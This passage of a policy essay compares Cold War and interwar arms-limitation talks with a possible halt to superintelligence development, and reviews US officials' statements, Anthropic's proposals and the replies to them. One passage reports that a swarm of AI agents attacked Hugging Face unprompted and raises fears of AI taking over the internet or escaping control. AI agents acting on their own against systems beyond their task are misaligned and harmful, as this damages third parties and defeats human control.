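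Soviet archives suggest that changing the order would not have produced an agreement. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a Wilson Center commentary by the historian David Holloway on cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, shows that both men followed the negotiations closely. In October a scientific adviser warned Molotov that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Molotov then proposed adding permanent international control with its own inspectors, within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved. Molotov had already told the United Nations that Baruch's plan was a device for keeping the American monopoly.

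But Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Stalin followed the talks closely, but Holloway concludes that this does not show he thought agreement possible or even desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. This is a late recollection, but it fits what Stalin was doing at the time. The Americans also had reasons to keep their bomb. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that Washington saw Soviet troops as a threat to eastern Europe while its own conventional forces were going home. The two sides were therefore probably close to a deadlock that better inspections would not have resolved.

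The commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The United States went on building bombs, and the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949. The month before, American intelligence had estimated mid-1953 as the most probable date.

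### Multiple-warhead missiles, 1969–74

By the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union each had enough missiles to destroy the other. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on strategic weapons, which would have preserved its large lead in missiles. The Soviet Union rejected the freeze for that reason, according to Kieninger's *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (2016). Soviet leaders wanted to negotiate only once they had caught up, and they had nearly done so by the time Richard Nixon became president in 1969.

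American engineers developed multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile deliver warheads to several different targets. The United States first justified them as a way to overwhelm the missile defences that the Soviet Union was building around Moscow. They also made a first strike more tempting, because a few missiles could now destroy many of the enemy's missiles in their silos. In 1969 the American arms control agency estimated that 400 large Soviet missiles might one day carry 3,200 accurate warheads, about three for each of the 1,054 American silos.

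Gerard Smith, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and led the American delegation to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to freeze their numbers of launchers and ban MIRVs and missile defences. He warned Nixon that leaving a weapon out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Nixon forbade him to propose the plan. Kieninger quotes Nixon recalling that the United States had held a ten-to-one superiority during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Nixon could no longer have that margin, but he and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, hoped to keep a lead in technology.

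Verifying a ban on MIRVs depended on monitoring flight tests, because satellites and radar could detect those but could not show whether a missile already in its silo carried one warhead or several. The United States had begun flight tests in August 1968, while the Soviet Union had not tested any MIRVs. When the delegations met in Vienna in April 1970, each proposed a ban that would have allowed the activity its own side most needed.

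| | Testing | Production | Deployment | Inspectors on site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American proposal | Banned | Allowed | Banned | Required |
| Soviet proposal | Allowed | Banned | Banned | None |

The American proposal would have stopped the Soviet Union from ever developing a reliable multiple-warhead missile (MIRV), while the United States stockpiled a design that already worked. The Soviet proposal would have let the Soviet Union catch up in testing, after which Washington could not have been sure that Soviet missiles carried only one warhead each. Congress wanted a ban, so the White House had to propose one, and Kieninger argues that Nixon and Kissinger included on-site inspections because they knew Moscow would refuse them.

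Raymond Garthoff, a senior member of the American delegation, supports much of this account. In GBH's *Interview with Raymond Garthoff* (1986), he said the delegation asked for permission to add a ban on production, which would have closed the loophole that most favoured the United States, but Washington refused. Senior Soviet officials later told him they believed their government would have accepted a ban on testing, even though it would have left the United States with the only tested design.

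Garthoff was more cautious in a later interview published by the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents. He thought Moscow had not yet decided, and that nobody would ever know what it would have chosen because Washington did not make its best offer. He said Moscow might have refused because, if the agreement had collapsed, the United States could have deployed MIRVs at once and the Soviet Union could not. This is the trailing state's worry about *c*, the chance that the leader gains dominance despite a halt, since a ban that came after the leader's tests would have left it with its knowledge and head start.

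The agreements that Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972 therefore limited neither MIRVs nor warheads. They allowed the Soviet Union more launchers than the United States, and a U.S. Defense Department history attributes the difference to the American advantage in technology. Kissinger told senators that the United States would keep its lead in warheads throughout the five-year agreement, even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs.

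The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in the summer of 1973 and deploying them in 1974. The United States had changed its position on limits before the tests began. In spring 1973, Kissinger's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* set out three options for Nixon. The most ambitious would have frozen all MIRVs, leaving the United States with 350 land-based missiles that carried them and 416 on submarines, and the Soviet Union with none. Kissinger admitted that this was one-sided and expected it to produce deadlock. Nixon chose a freeze on land-based MIRVs alone, under which the United States would keep its 350 and the Soviet Union would have none. In return, the Soviets could keep their larger number of missiles.

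Brezhnev rejected the idea in May 1973. Kissinger told the defence secretary that the American position was "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". In November 1974 Brezhnev and Nixon's successor, Gerald Ford, agreed to limit each side to 1,320 missiles with MIRVs, but the treaty that was to contain the limit never came into force. Kieninger calls the episode a self-defeating mistake, because a technology meant to restore American superiority ended up threatening American missiles. His judgement depends on the Soviets having been willing to accept a ban in 1969 or 1970. Garthoff's evidence makes this plausible but does not prove it. It is clearer that Washington had more to offer before the Soviet tests than after them.

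### The limit on missile defences

The same talks did produce a lasting limit on missile defences. In June 1967, when the Soviet Union was building a system around Moscow and the United States had not decided to build one, President Lyndon Johnson pressed the Soviet premier, Alexey Kosygin, to negotiate, but Kosygin changed the subject. By late 1969, after Johnson had approved a thin defence and Nixon a new version of it, most Western observers thought the Soviets wanted to ban such systems completely. In December 1970 the Soviets formally proposed an agreement on defences alone.

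Soviet interest in limits grew as an American defence became more likely. This fits the idea that fear of a rival's weapon makes a state more willing to limit it, though cost mattered too. *Nixon and Arms Control* (University of Virginia Press) notes that a treaty covering only defences would also have let Moscow keep modernising its missiles.

The American government accepted limits on missile defences partly because its programme was in political trouble. In August 1969 the Senate split evenly on an amendment to stop the Safeguard missile-defence system, and the vice president broke the tie against it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site. That was too few for either side to block the other's retaliation.

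### Reykjavik, 1986

President Ronald Reagan reopened the question of missile defence in 1983 with the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a partly space-based shield against nuclear missiles. He hoped the shield would one day make the missiles useless. According to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, the Soviet Union worried that successful tests in space could lead to offensive weapons there. A shield could also support a first strike, since even an imperfect one might stop the few enemy missiles that survived the attack.

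In Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered Reagan large concessions in exchange for limits on SDI. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, he proposed a 50% cut in both sides' strategic weapons and the removal of intermediate-range missiles from Europe. In return, both sides would promise to stay in the ABM Treaty for at least ten years and test strategic defences only in laboratories during that time. In the Soviet transcript in the National Security Archive's *M S Gorbachev's Talks with R Reagan in Reykjavik* (1993), Gorbachev proposes a ban on testing any space component of missile defence in space.

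In the final American offer at Reykjavik, Reagan accepted ten years of strict compliance with the ABM Treaty, while the United States continued the "research, development, and testing" that the treaty permitted (National Security Archive, *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks*, 1986). Reagan said on television afterwards that both countries would have eliminated all their offensive ballistic missiles over the same ten years. Either could then have deployed defences.

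The two leaders were close to abolishing ballistic missiles, and the main obstacle was whether SDI could be tested outside the laboratory. Their governments read the 1972 ABM Treaty differently. In October 1985 Reagan's national security adviser had announced a new interpretation that allowed much more SDI testing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact*, Gerard Smith, who had negotiated the treaty, said the new reading would gut it. Washington promised to observe the narrow reading for the time being but insisted that the broader one was correct. Moscow could therefore expect the range of "permitted" SDI tests to widen over ten years.

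Reagan did not see himself as seeking an advantage. According to the U.S. State Department record, he asked what objection there could be to defences after ten years unless somebody was hiding something. He also offered to share the technology with the Soviet Union. Gorbachev replied that he could not take this seriously, because the United States would not even share oil-drilling equipment. This was a commitment problem, since a future president could easily break the promise once the defences existed. Reagan also worried that Congress would stop funding SDI if it had to stay in the laboratory, so a limit that Gorbachev described as a delay might have ended the programme.

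Neither government knew whether Reagan's missile shield would work. The Los Angeles Times article *'Star Wars' Plan Stirs Soviet Fears of U.S. Arms Superiority* pointed out that Moscow demanded limits on a system it had ridiculed as ineffective and easy to get around. In April 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society concluded that the shield's directed-energy weapons, such as lasers, would need a decade or more of research before anyone could judge whether they were practical. The United States never deployed the system Reagan had imagined, but the belief that it might work was enough to prevent the largest nuclear reductions either country had ever discussed.

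### Did the Soviets lose interest in limits as their fear faded?

Gorbachev softened his position quickly. Politburo notes from 30 October 1986, two weeks after the summit, show that he had largely accepted Reagan's wording on SDI research, according to the National Security Archive. But it was too late for a deal, because the Iran-Contra scandal was about to weaken Reagan and remove some of his key aides, and the American military opposed abolishing ballistic missiles, since the conventional forces needed to replace them would cost too much.

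The Soviet government later separated SDI from its other negotiations. In February 1987 Gorbachev agreed to negotiate on intermediate-range missiles without settling SDI first, and he and Reagan signed a treaty eliminating them that December. In September 1989 his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, said the Soviet Union no longer required an agreement on SDI before signing a treaty on strategic missiles. The two countries signed that treaty in 1991, though Moscow reserved the right to withdraw if the United States broke the ABM Treaty.

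Soviet advisers had also become less afraid of SDI. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, newly back from internal exile, told a Moscow conference in February 1987 that SDI would be an expensive and ineffective Maginot Line in space, which an attacker could overcome more cheaply than the defender could build it. He urged the government to stop making missile cuts conditional on limits to SDI.

As fear of SDI faded, Moscow cared less about limiting it but became more willing to cut other weapons. This broadly supports the trailing state's calculation, in which a smaller loss from domination, *L*, reduces the value of a reliable halt. However, two weeks is a short time for fear to fade, so the shift recorded on 30 October may have been a bargaining concession from a government that still worried about SDI. The Soviet economy was also in trouble, which gave Gorbachev a reason to spend less on arms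 regardless of any American weapon.

### The Washington Naval Conference, 1921–22

After the First World War, Britain still had the largest fleet, but the United States had the greatest capacity to build ships. Congress had approved ten battleships and six battlecruisers in 1916, and finishing them would have given the United States a navy at least as strong as Britain's. Japan, the third naval power, had its own building programme and was spending close to a third of its government budget on the navy.

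On 12 November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington with a detailed proposal that surprised the other delegations. He proposed that nobody start building a capital ship (a battleship or battlecruiser) for ten years. The United States would scrap 30 capital ships, Britain 19 and Japan 17. Fifteen of the American ships were still under construction, and the United States had already spent more than $330 million on them.

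Britain accepted equality with the United States because it could not afford to outbuild it. Japan was harder to persuade. Hughes proposed a ratio of ten American ships to ten British and six Japanese, but Tokyo wanted seven. According to Sadao Asada's *From Mahan to Pearl Harbor* (2006), Japanese naval planners thought that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need to be at least 50% stronger than the defender. At ten to seven, the American fleet would be only 43% stronger than Japan's, but at ten to six it would be 67% stronger.

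Hughes met this fear with a concession on bases. The United States would not fortify the Philippines or Guam any further, and Britain would leave Hong Kong as it was. Without strong bases near Japan, even a larger American fleet would struggle to attack, so Japan could accept a ratio of ten to six. Its chief delegate, the navy minister Katō Tomosaburō, also recognised that Japan would fall further behind in an unlimited race, because the United States was so much richer. Hughes was helped to hold firm by American codebreakers, who had learned from Japanese cables that the Japanese government would accept that ratio if it had to.

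The five leading naval powers, including France and Italy, signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922. All five soon began competing in cruisers and other ships whose numbers the treaty did not limit. But its pause in building capital ships, extended in 1930, lasted until the end of 1936. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty because its navy no longer accepted a lower tonnage ratio than Britain and the United States.

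### Comparing the cases

| Limit | State ahead | Who proposed it | Effect on the leader's advantage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval holiday, 1912–13 | Britain | Britain | Kept | Germany declined |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | United States | United States | Kept until controls worked, then much reduced | Soviet Union blocked it |
| Strategic freeze, 1964 | United States | United States | Kept | Soviet Union refused |
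| MIRV ban, 1970 | United States | Both, on different terms | Kept under the American terms; open to Soviet catch-up under the Soviet ones | No ban |
| Missile defence, 1972 | Neither had a useful defence | Both | Neither side could gain one | Treaty |
| Land-based MIRV freeze, 1973 | United States | United States | Kept | Soviet Union refused |
| SDI, 1986 | United States | Soviet Union | Delayed by at least ten years, perhaps for good | United States refused |
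| Capital ships, 1921–22 | United States in building capacity, Britain in ships | United States | American potential lead over Britain given up, lead over Japan kept | Treaty |

Trailing states refused every clear attempt to freeze a leader's advantage, as Roussel and colleagues' model predicts for a pause that leaves the odds of winning unchanged. In that version of the model, the leader is easier to persuade. When a limit would have removed the advantage, as with SDI, the leader refused, as the model predicts for a halt that ends the contest. The history is therefore consistent with both versions, and the terms of the halt seem to have mattered more than either country's general willingness to negotiate. This support is limited because six of the table's eight rows come from a single rivalry between two governments, whose suspicion of each other might have led them to reject almost any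 proposal.

The leaders also tended to overestimate how long their lead would last. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb about four years before the date American intelligence thought most probable, and Kieninger finds that Nixon and Kissinger misjudged the speed of the Soviet MIRV programme. In both cases the United States later faced a rival that had the weapon, with no agreement to limit it. A government that refuses a halt because it is ahead should allow for the same error in its estimate of *p*. The Soviets made the opposite mistake over SDI, fearing a shield that the United States could not build.

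The treaties of 1922 and 1972 both left each country able to defend itself. Japan was protected by its distance from the United States and the weakness of American bases, and the two nuclear powers could still retaliate. In both cases, the American lead also depended partly on spending that Congress might not have approved. In 1921 many members wanted to cut naval spending, and in 1969 the Senate nearly stopped Safeguard. A leading power whose legislature will not fund the race has a lower *p* than its factories and laboratories suggest, so it gives up less by stopping.

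Compliance was also unusually easy to check, because a battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreign agents could watch, and a missile defence needed huge radars. The MIRV talks show how quickly this can change. A MIRV ban would have been fairly easy to monitor before the first tests, harder after the Americans had finished theirs, and hardest once both sides had deployed the missiles.

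### How far do the cases apply to superintelligence?

None of these negotiations involved a technology that improves itself. An American MIRV did not help engineers design the next one faster, so the Soviet Union could start five years late and still deploy similar missiles. Germany and the Soviet Union could refuse a freeze partly because they could survive being a few years behind. A state that believed a rival's AI would soon improve without limit might think it had no time to catch up. It might then accept a limit that kept it in second place, as Japan did, or attack, which none of the trailing powers in these negotiations did to stop the weapon under discussion. The same belief would make the leader more reluctant to accept a limit than Nixon was, since he wanted a margin but never expected MIRVs to make American dominance permanent.

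None of these governments thought its own weapon might escape its control, either. They feared war and accidents, but a battleship or a warhead would not pursue goals of its own, so the risk of losing control, *d*, was effectively zero in the leader's calculation. With *d* at zero, and if victory is as valuable as defeat is harmful, a leader with better than even odds refuses any halt that would end the contest without a winner. Past refusals are therefore weak evidence of how a government that puts *d* at 10% or 15% would act. The two differences have opposite effects, and we cannot tell from these cases which would matter more.

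The history of missile testing is probably the most useful part of the comparison with AI. Missile tests crossed open sky, where the other side could track them by radar. AI training runs take place inside buildings, and satellites can find the buildings but can't see what the computers are doing. Verifying a limit on training would therefore require on-site inspectors, which Moscow refused in 1970. A limit on AI would also need to come early, because a state that had already built and tested a self-improving system would still know how to build another after a ban. A MIRV ban in 1970 would similarly have left the United States with the only working design.

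## Has the belief shaped American policy?

American officials usually explain their refusal to slow AI development by pointing to China, but this does not show that they believe in a decisive strategic advantage. A government may simply fear falling behind a rival, or it may want investment and jobs. Only a claim that the winner will dominate permanently is evidence of the belief. In the leader's inequality, a government with these ordinary motives attaches a much smaller *V* to winning, so it has less reason to refuse a halt.

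### How the idea reached Washington

Officials in Washington talked about an AI race with China before they talked about superintelligence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates the fear of such a race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The next year Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would help Chinese companies get ahead. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. People could support all of these positions without believing that AI would give one country permanent dominance.

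The belief came from people who studied catastrophic risks, some of whom went into government. Jason Matheny worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, then at Schmidt's commission, and was one of several officials who helped prepare the Biden administration's export controls on advanced chips. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with such risks, funded RAND, CSET and a programme that placed AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies. Transformer discloses that the foundation is also its main funder.

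Transformer attributes Biden's chip controls partly to the belief that the first country to build AGI would gain irreversible dominance. The timing fits this explanation poorly, because the controls came out in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT. Transformer itself says policy circles took up three linked ideas after ChatGPT: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. The belief probably does more to explain why the administration kept tightening the controls until it left office. By January 2025, Axios was reporting that every background conversation with Biden's senior team came back to China.

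### Situational Awareness and the call for a Manhattan Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness (2024) is the best-known statement of the belief. It compares a lead in superintelligence to the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to bring a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's. He thinks "mere months" might be enough if the intelligence explosion were fast. The analogy is weakest for nuclear-armed rivals, the most important case, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner argues that better sensors, swarms of tiny drones and mass-produced interceptors could overcome a nuclear deterrent, but these technologies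 face the objections about testing and construction time already described.

He calls a safety treaty "fanciful" because he thinks a government that takes AI seriously enough to fear losing control of it will also see that being months behind could mean being left behind for good. Even if governments that fear the technology always want it too, a halt could still be the better choice, because the leader's decision depends on how large the danger is compared with the prize. If two governments both expected superintelligence to be overwhelmingly powerful, but one put the risk of losing control at 2% and the other at 30%, only the first would have much reason to race.

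In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a race to AGI its leading recommendation. It asked Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, with long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The commission did not argue in the recommendation that the first country to build AGI would dominate the others, so the recommendation is better evidence that talk of a race had spread than that this belief had. A year later Trump launched the Genesis Mission. Its founding order also invoked the Manhattan Project, but the mission's purpose was to use AI in scientific research.

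Before the 2025 inauguration, Dario Amodei and Matt Pottinger, Trump's former deputy national security adviser, urged Trump to secure a "historic advantage" through faster AI development and strong export controls. In their Wall Street Journal article, *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), they predicted that AI would probably be smarter than Nobel laureates in most fields of science by 2027. The day after attending the inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI War".

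### What officials have said about slowing down

Vice President JD Vance gave two different reasons in 2025 for pressing ahead with AI. At an AI summit in Paris that February, he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not about safety, and his reason was economic. The National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank, treats that speech as the turning point in the administration's policy. In May the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could pause if AI became dangerous. Vance said he did not know, because if America paused and China did not, Americans might end up enslaved to Chinese AI. He also said he had read the scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues had published that spring.

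The AI Action Plan of July 2025 is mainly about removing regulation, building data centres and getting other countries to use American technology. Its opening claim that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI sounds like belief in a decisive strategic advantage, but the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) notes that the administration describes the race as economic and technological. David Sacks, then the White House's chief AI official, said that winning means the world runs on American technology instead of China's. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea that AGI would arrive soon a harmful distraction and said events had all but disproved it.

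The Trump administration's chip policy suggests that it doesn't believe the first to build superintelligence would rule the rest. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved customers in China, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. Sacks had argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for Chinese companies to learn to make their own. A government that expected the first builder to dominate would be unlikely to sell its closest rival the means to build superintelligence.

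By the summer of 2026 the tone had changed. In June Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he went further: "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." According to The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*, he added that nothing else would matter if China pulled away, and implied that America's large defence budget would not protect it. This is the closest any of these officials has come to expressing the belief. However, he was speaking at a Breitbart News event, and the remarks appeared to be aimed at people who oppose new data centres near their homes.

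NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes Bessent as saying, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." Like Vance, he was worried that America would stop alone. Neither said that America should refuse a halt that China would honor. In the leader's inequality, a greater fear of defeat makes such a halt more attractive, so an official who believes what Bessent said about losing should be interested in inspections.

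Trump's reason is harder to classify. On 13 September, the day after Amodei called for a slower pace, he said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Chen, *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*). He repeated the slogan on social media that week, alongside complaints about a "SICK conspiracy" against data centres. He may have meant that the winner takes everything, or very little. Unlike Bessent and Vance, he gave the lead itself as a reason not to slow down, an attitude that would produce a deadlock if combined with a belief in dominance.

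| Statement | Reason given | Evidence for the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Vance in Paris, February 2025 | Economy | None |
| Vance to Douthat, May 2025 | Chinese domination if only America pauses | Some, as a fear of losing |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Economy, global use of American technology, military strength | Weak, despite the word "dominance" |
| Bessent, June 2026 | China getting ahead | None; ordinary competition |
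| Bessent, September 2026 | Nothing else matters if China wins | Strongest, as a fear of losing |
| Trump, September 2026 | Keeping the lead; "whoever wins AI wins" | Unclear |

The administration also acted less single-mindedly than its slogans suggested. The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington* reported that Trump's team was divided over whether to negotiate with China at all, and that senior officials doubted anyone could verify or enforce an agreement. Over the summer, parts of the administration had come to support a loose federal framework for releasing the most advanced models, and in September the administration agreed to a dialogue with Beijing on AI. Doubts about verification are as much an obstacle to cooperation in a stag hunt as in a prisoner's dilemma, so they do not show which game these officials thought they were playing.

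### Anthropic's plan for a lasting lead

The laboratories have described the stakes in more detail than the government has. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that the United States could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. To do so, it argues, Washington would have to stop chip smuggling, distillation, and Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres.

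The plan depends on America's lead in computing power. Anthropic cites an analysis in which the Chinese company Huawei produces 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and a study in which tighter controls would leave America with about 11 times as much as China's AI sector. Anthropic expects this advantage to compound as models help to build their successors. In the best case, American laboratories would release abilities in 2028 that China would not have until 2029 or 2030. A lead of that size is plausible if America has that much more computing power, since Astral Codex Ten estimates that a tenfold advantage is worth one or two years. But America already had a chip advantage of roughly that size, and the measured gap between released models was still well under a year. Anthropic attributes the smaller gap to smuggling and distillation, so its forecast depends on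 whether Washington can stop both.

Anthropic denies that the race has a finish line "after which one side will conclusively secure victory". It expects a continuing contest in which adoption, exports and political stability matter as well as the quality of models. But it accepts the claims about self-improvement and a widening margin, since it describes a lead that reinforces itself and an "overwhelming" advantage that would deter aggression. It hopes this margin would give America influence over the rules for AI and more leverage in talks with Beijing, but does not claim that it would let America dominate China.

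People can oppose a pause without believing in a decisive advantage. In *AI Race*, written after the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, Prasad and Welch distinguish a definite race, like a marathon, from an indefinite one, like the naval race before 1914, in which a country that fell behind could always build more ships. They place AI in the second group. They still favor racing, because a Chinese government that was briefly ahead and expected to fall back might see its last chance to take Taiwan. Their objection would be weaker if both countries stopped together, since a halt that preserved the balance would not give China a temporary lead.

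Anthropic also claims that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. Sarah Heck, its head of public policy, put the point more bluntly in September, saying "You cannot do safety from second place," though the Los Angeles Times reported this as her answer to a question about domestic regulation. A large lead gives the leader time to be careful, as Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts. The claim about talks has weaker support, because trailing states in the earlier arms negotiations repeatedly rejected limits that would have kept them behind.

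### Pacing the frontier

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for the industry to slow down, for two reasons. AI had been advancing far faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading laboratory, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to having the evaluators.

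Pacing is much less than a halt. Amodei says that it does not mean stopping training or technical progress, only giving companies enough time to make each model safe. His section on China also makes a mutual halt harder to imagine. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (KPBS, 2026) and *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quote passages in which he agrees with Bessent about the "grave danger" of a Chinese lead and writes that Chinese projects could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. He asked Washington to keep withholding advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked it to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres.

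Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, which limits the total delay to the size of the lead. If American laboratories are seven months ahead and drop to half speed while Chinese laboratories keep their usual pace, the lead disappears after 14 months, and the Americans have been delayed by seven. Slowing to a different speed would change how long the lead lasts but not the total delay. Amodei hopes that slowing down might provide "an extra year or two", but most estimates put the lead at four to nine months. A delay of one to two years would need either China's agreement or the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes export controls will provide. This calculation is somewhat too pessimistic if Chinese laboratories depend on copying American models, since they would then slow down too.

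### The replies

The heads of the other leading American laboratories mostly agreed. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support, and that Altman promised to admit evaluators too. When Trump rejected a slowdown, Altman replied that he could win the Nobel Peace Prize. Alberto thinks pacing need not threaten the American lead because China is too far behind, but the calculation above suggests this is true only for a short delay.

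*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) defended Trump's instincts from the racing side. Bauschard agrees that America cannot just stop while China continues, but asks how a lead on a frontier model would become military domination. Drones also need minerals, factories, trained crews and supply lines, and a country might lead in models while its rival led in robots. He sees a contradiction in an essay that warns of AI escaping human control and then assumes that China's AI would obey China. An overwhelming American lead might also make Beijing think it was running out of time to act, which is the danger that Katzke and Futerman describe.

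Amodei's language also drew criticism. A policy adviser's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), called it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei had labelled it "militarily existential". Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accused him of agitating for an AI Cold War and noted that he had told CBS News he has "a hawkish position on China". Among Chinese state newspapers, the Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook", and China Daily wrote that a global safety framework that excludes China "is not quite global". Amodei's plan does include China at its third step, but it asks Washington to restrict China's chips in the meantime, so Beijing would be negotiating from a position the plan had deliberately weakened.

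### Who gains from racing and from pacing

Many people who promote the race profit from it. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*, and Transformer puts its assets at more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon contract. Palantir, whose chief executive Alex Karp also says America must dominate AI, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money, but one official concluded it was a sales pitch.

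Opponents of AI regulation have also used the race with China as an argument. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. The following year the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry and oppose policies that would help China.

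Those who argue for pacing have interests too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive wanted to slow. It was preparing to go public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. An agreed slowdown could protect a front-runner, and tighter chip controls would hurt its Chinese competitors. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes China Daily making a similar charge, that the essay was meant to slow China's advance and keep investors interested. In its November filing, Anthropic told investors that the same feedback Amodei had called a danger two months earlier was an advantage.

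Nvidia makes money by selling chips to China and argues that America wins by sharing its technology, while Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and wants the sales stopped. These commercial interests do not make the companies' claims false, but they do make them weaker evidence of what the companies sincerely believe. A government can still act on an exaggerated claim, which is why Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the researchers whose work Transformer draws on, calls the race to a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could fulfil itself.

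### Surveys and exercises

Few studies have tested how the belief affects people's choices. The closest survey experiment is in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018. Some respondents read a warning that China was gathering what it needed to win an AI arms race. Others read about the risk that a race would lead to war, or about dangers to humanity as a whole, and a control group read none of these messages. All respondents then rated how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China.

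The warning about China did not measurably change respondents' answers, while reading about the risk of war slightly reduced support for military investment. On average, respondents weakly agreed with both policies, and many saw no conflict between them. The warning about China resembled the belief in likening China's effort to the Manhattan Project, but it did not say that the winner would dominate permanently. The experiment also predates ChatGPT, and its respondents were members of the public, not the officials who would negotiate a halt.

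A 2025 Gallup poll of more than 3,000 adults found that four in five wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while about one in ten preferred speed. Most also thought it important for America to have more advanced AI than other countries. An American president who accepted a slower pace would therefore have some public support, though the poll did not cover superintelligence or a treaty with China.

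Exercises come closer to the decisions of governments but measure them less precisely. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues reviewed 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players lead governments and AI companies as AI becomes radically more powerful. Races repeatedly destabilised the game's world, and players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. The evidence is the organisers' observations, and they did not vary players' beliefs about dominance between sessions. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, players who expected a first-mover advantage gave different advice from those who did not, but they arrived with those expectations. People already inclined to act aggressively may have been readier to believe in the advantage, so the exercise cannot show that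 the belief caused the advice.

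## How does Beijing see the prospect of American dominance?

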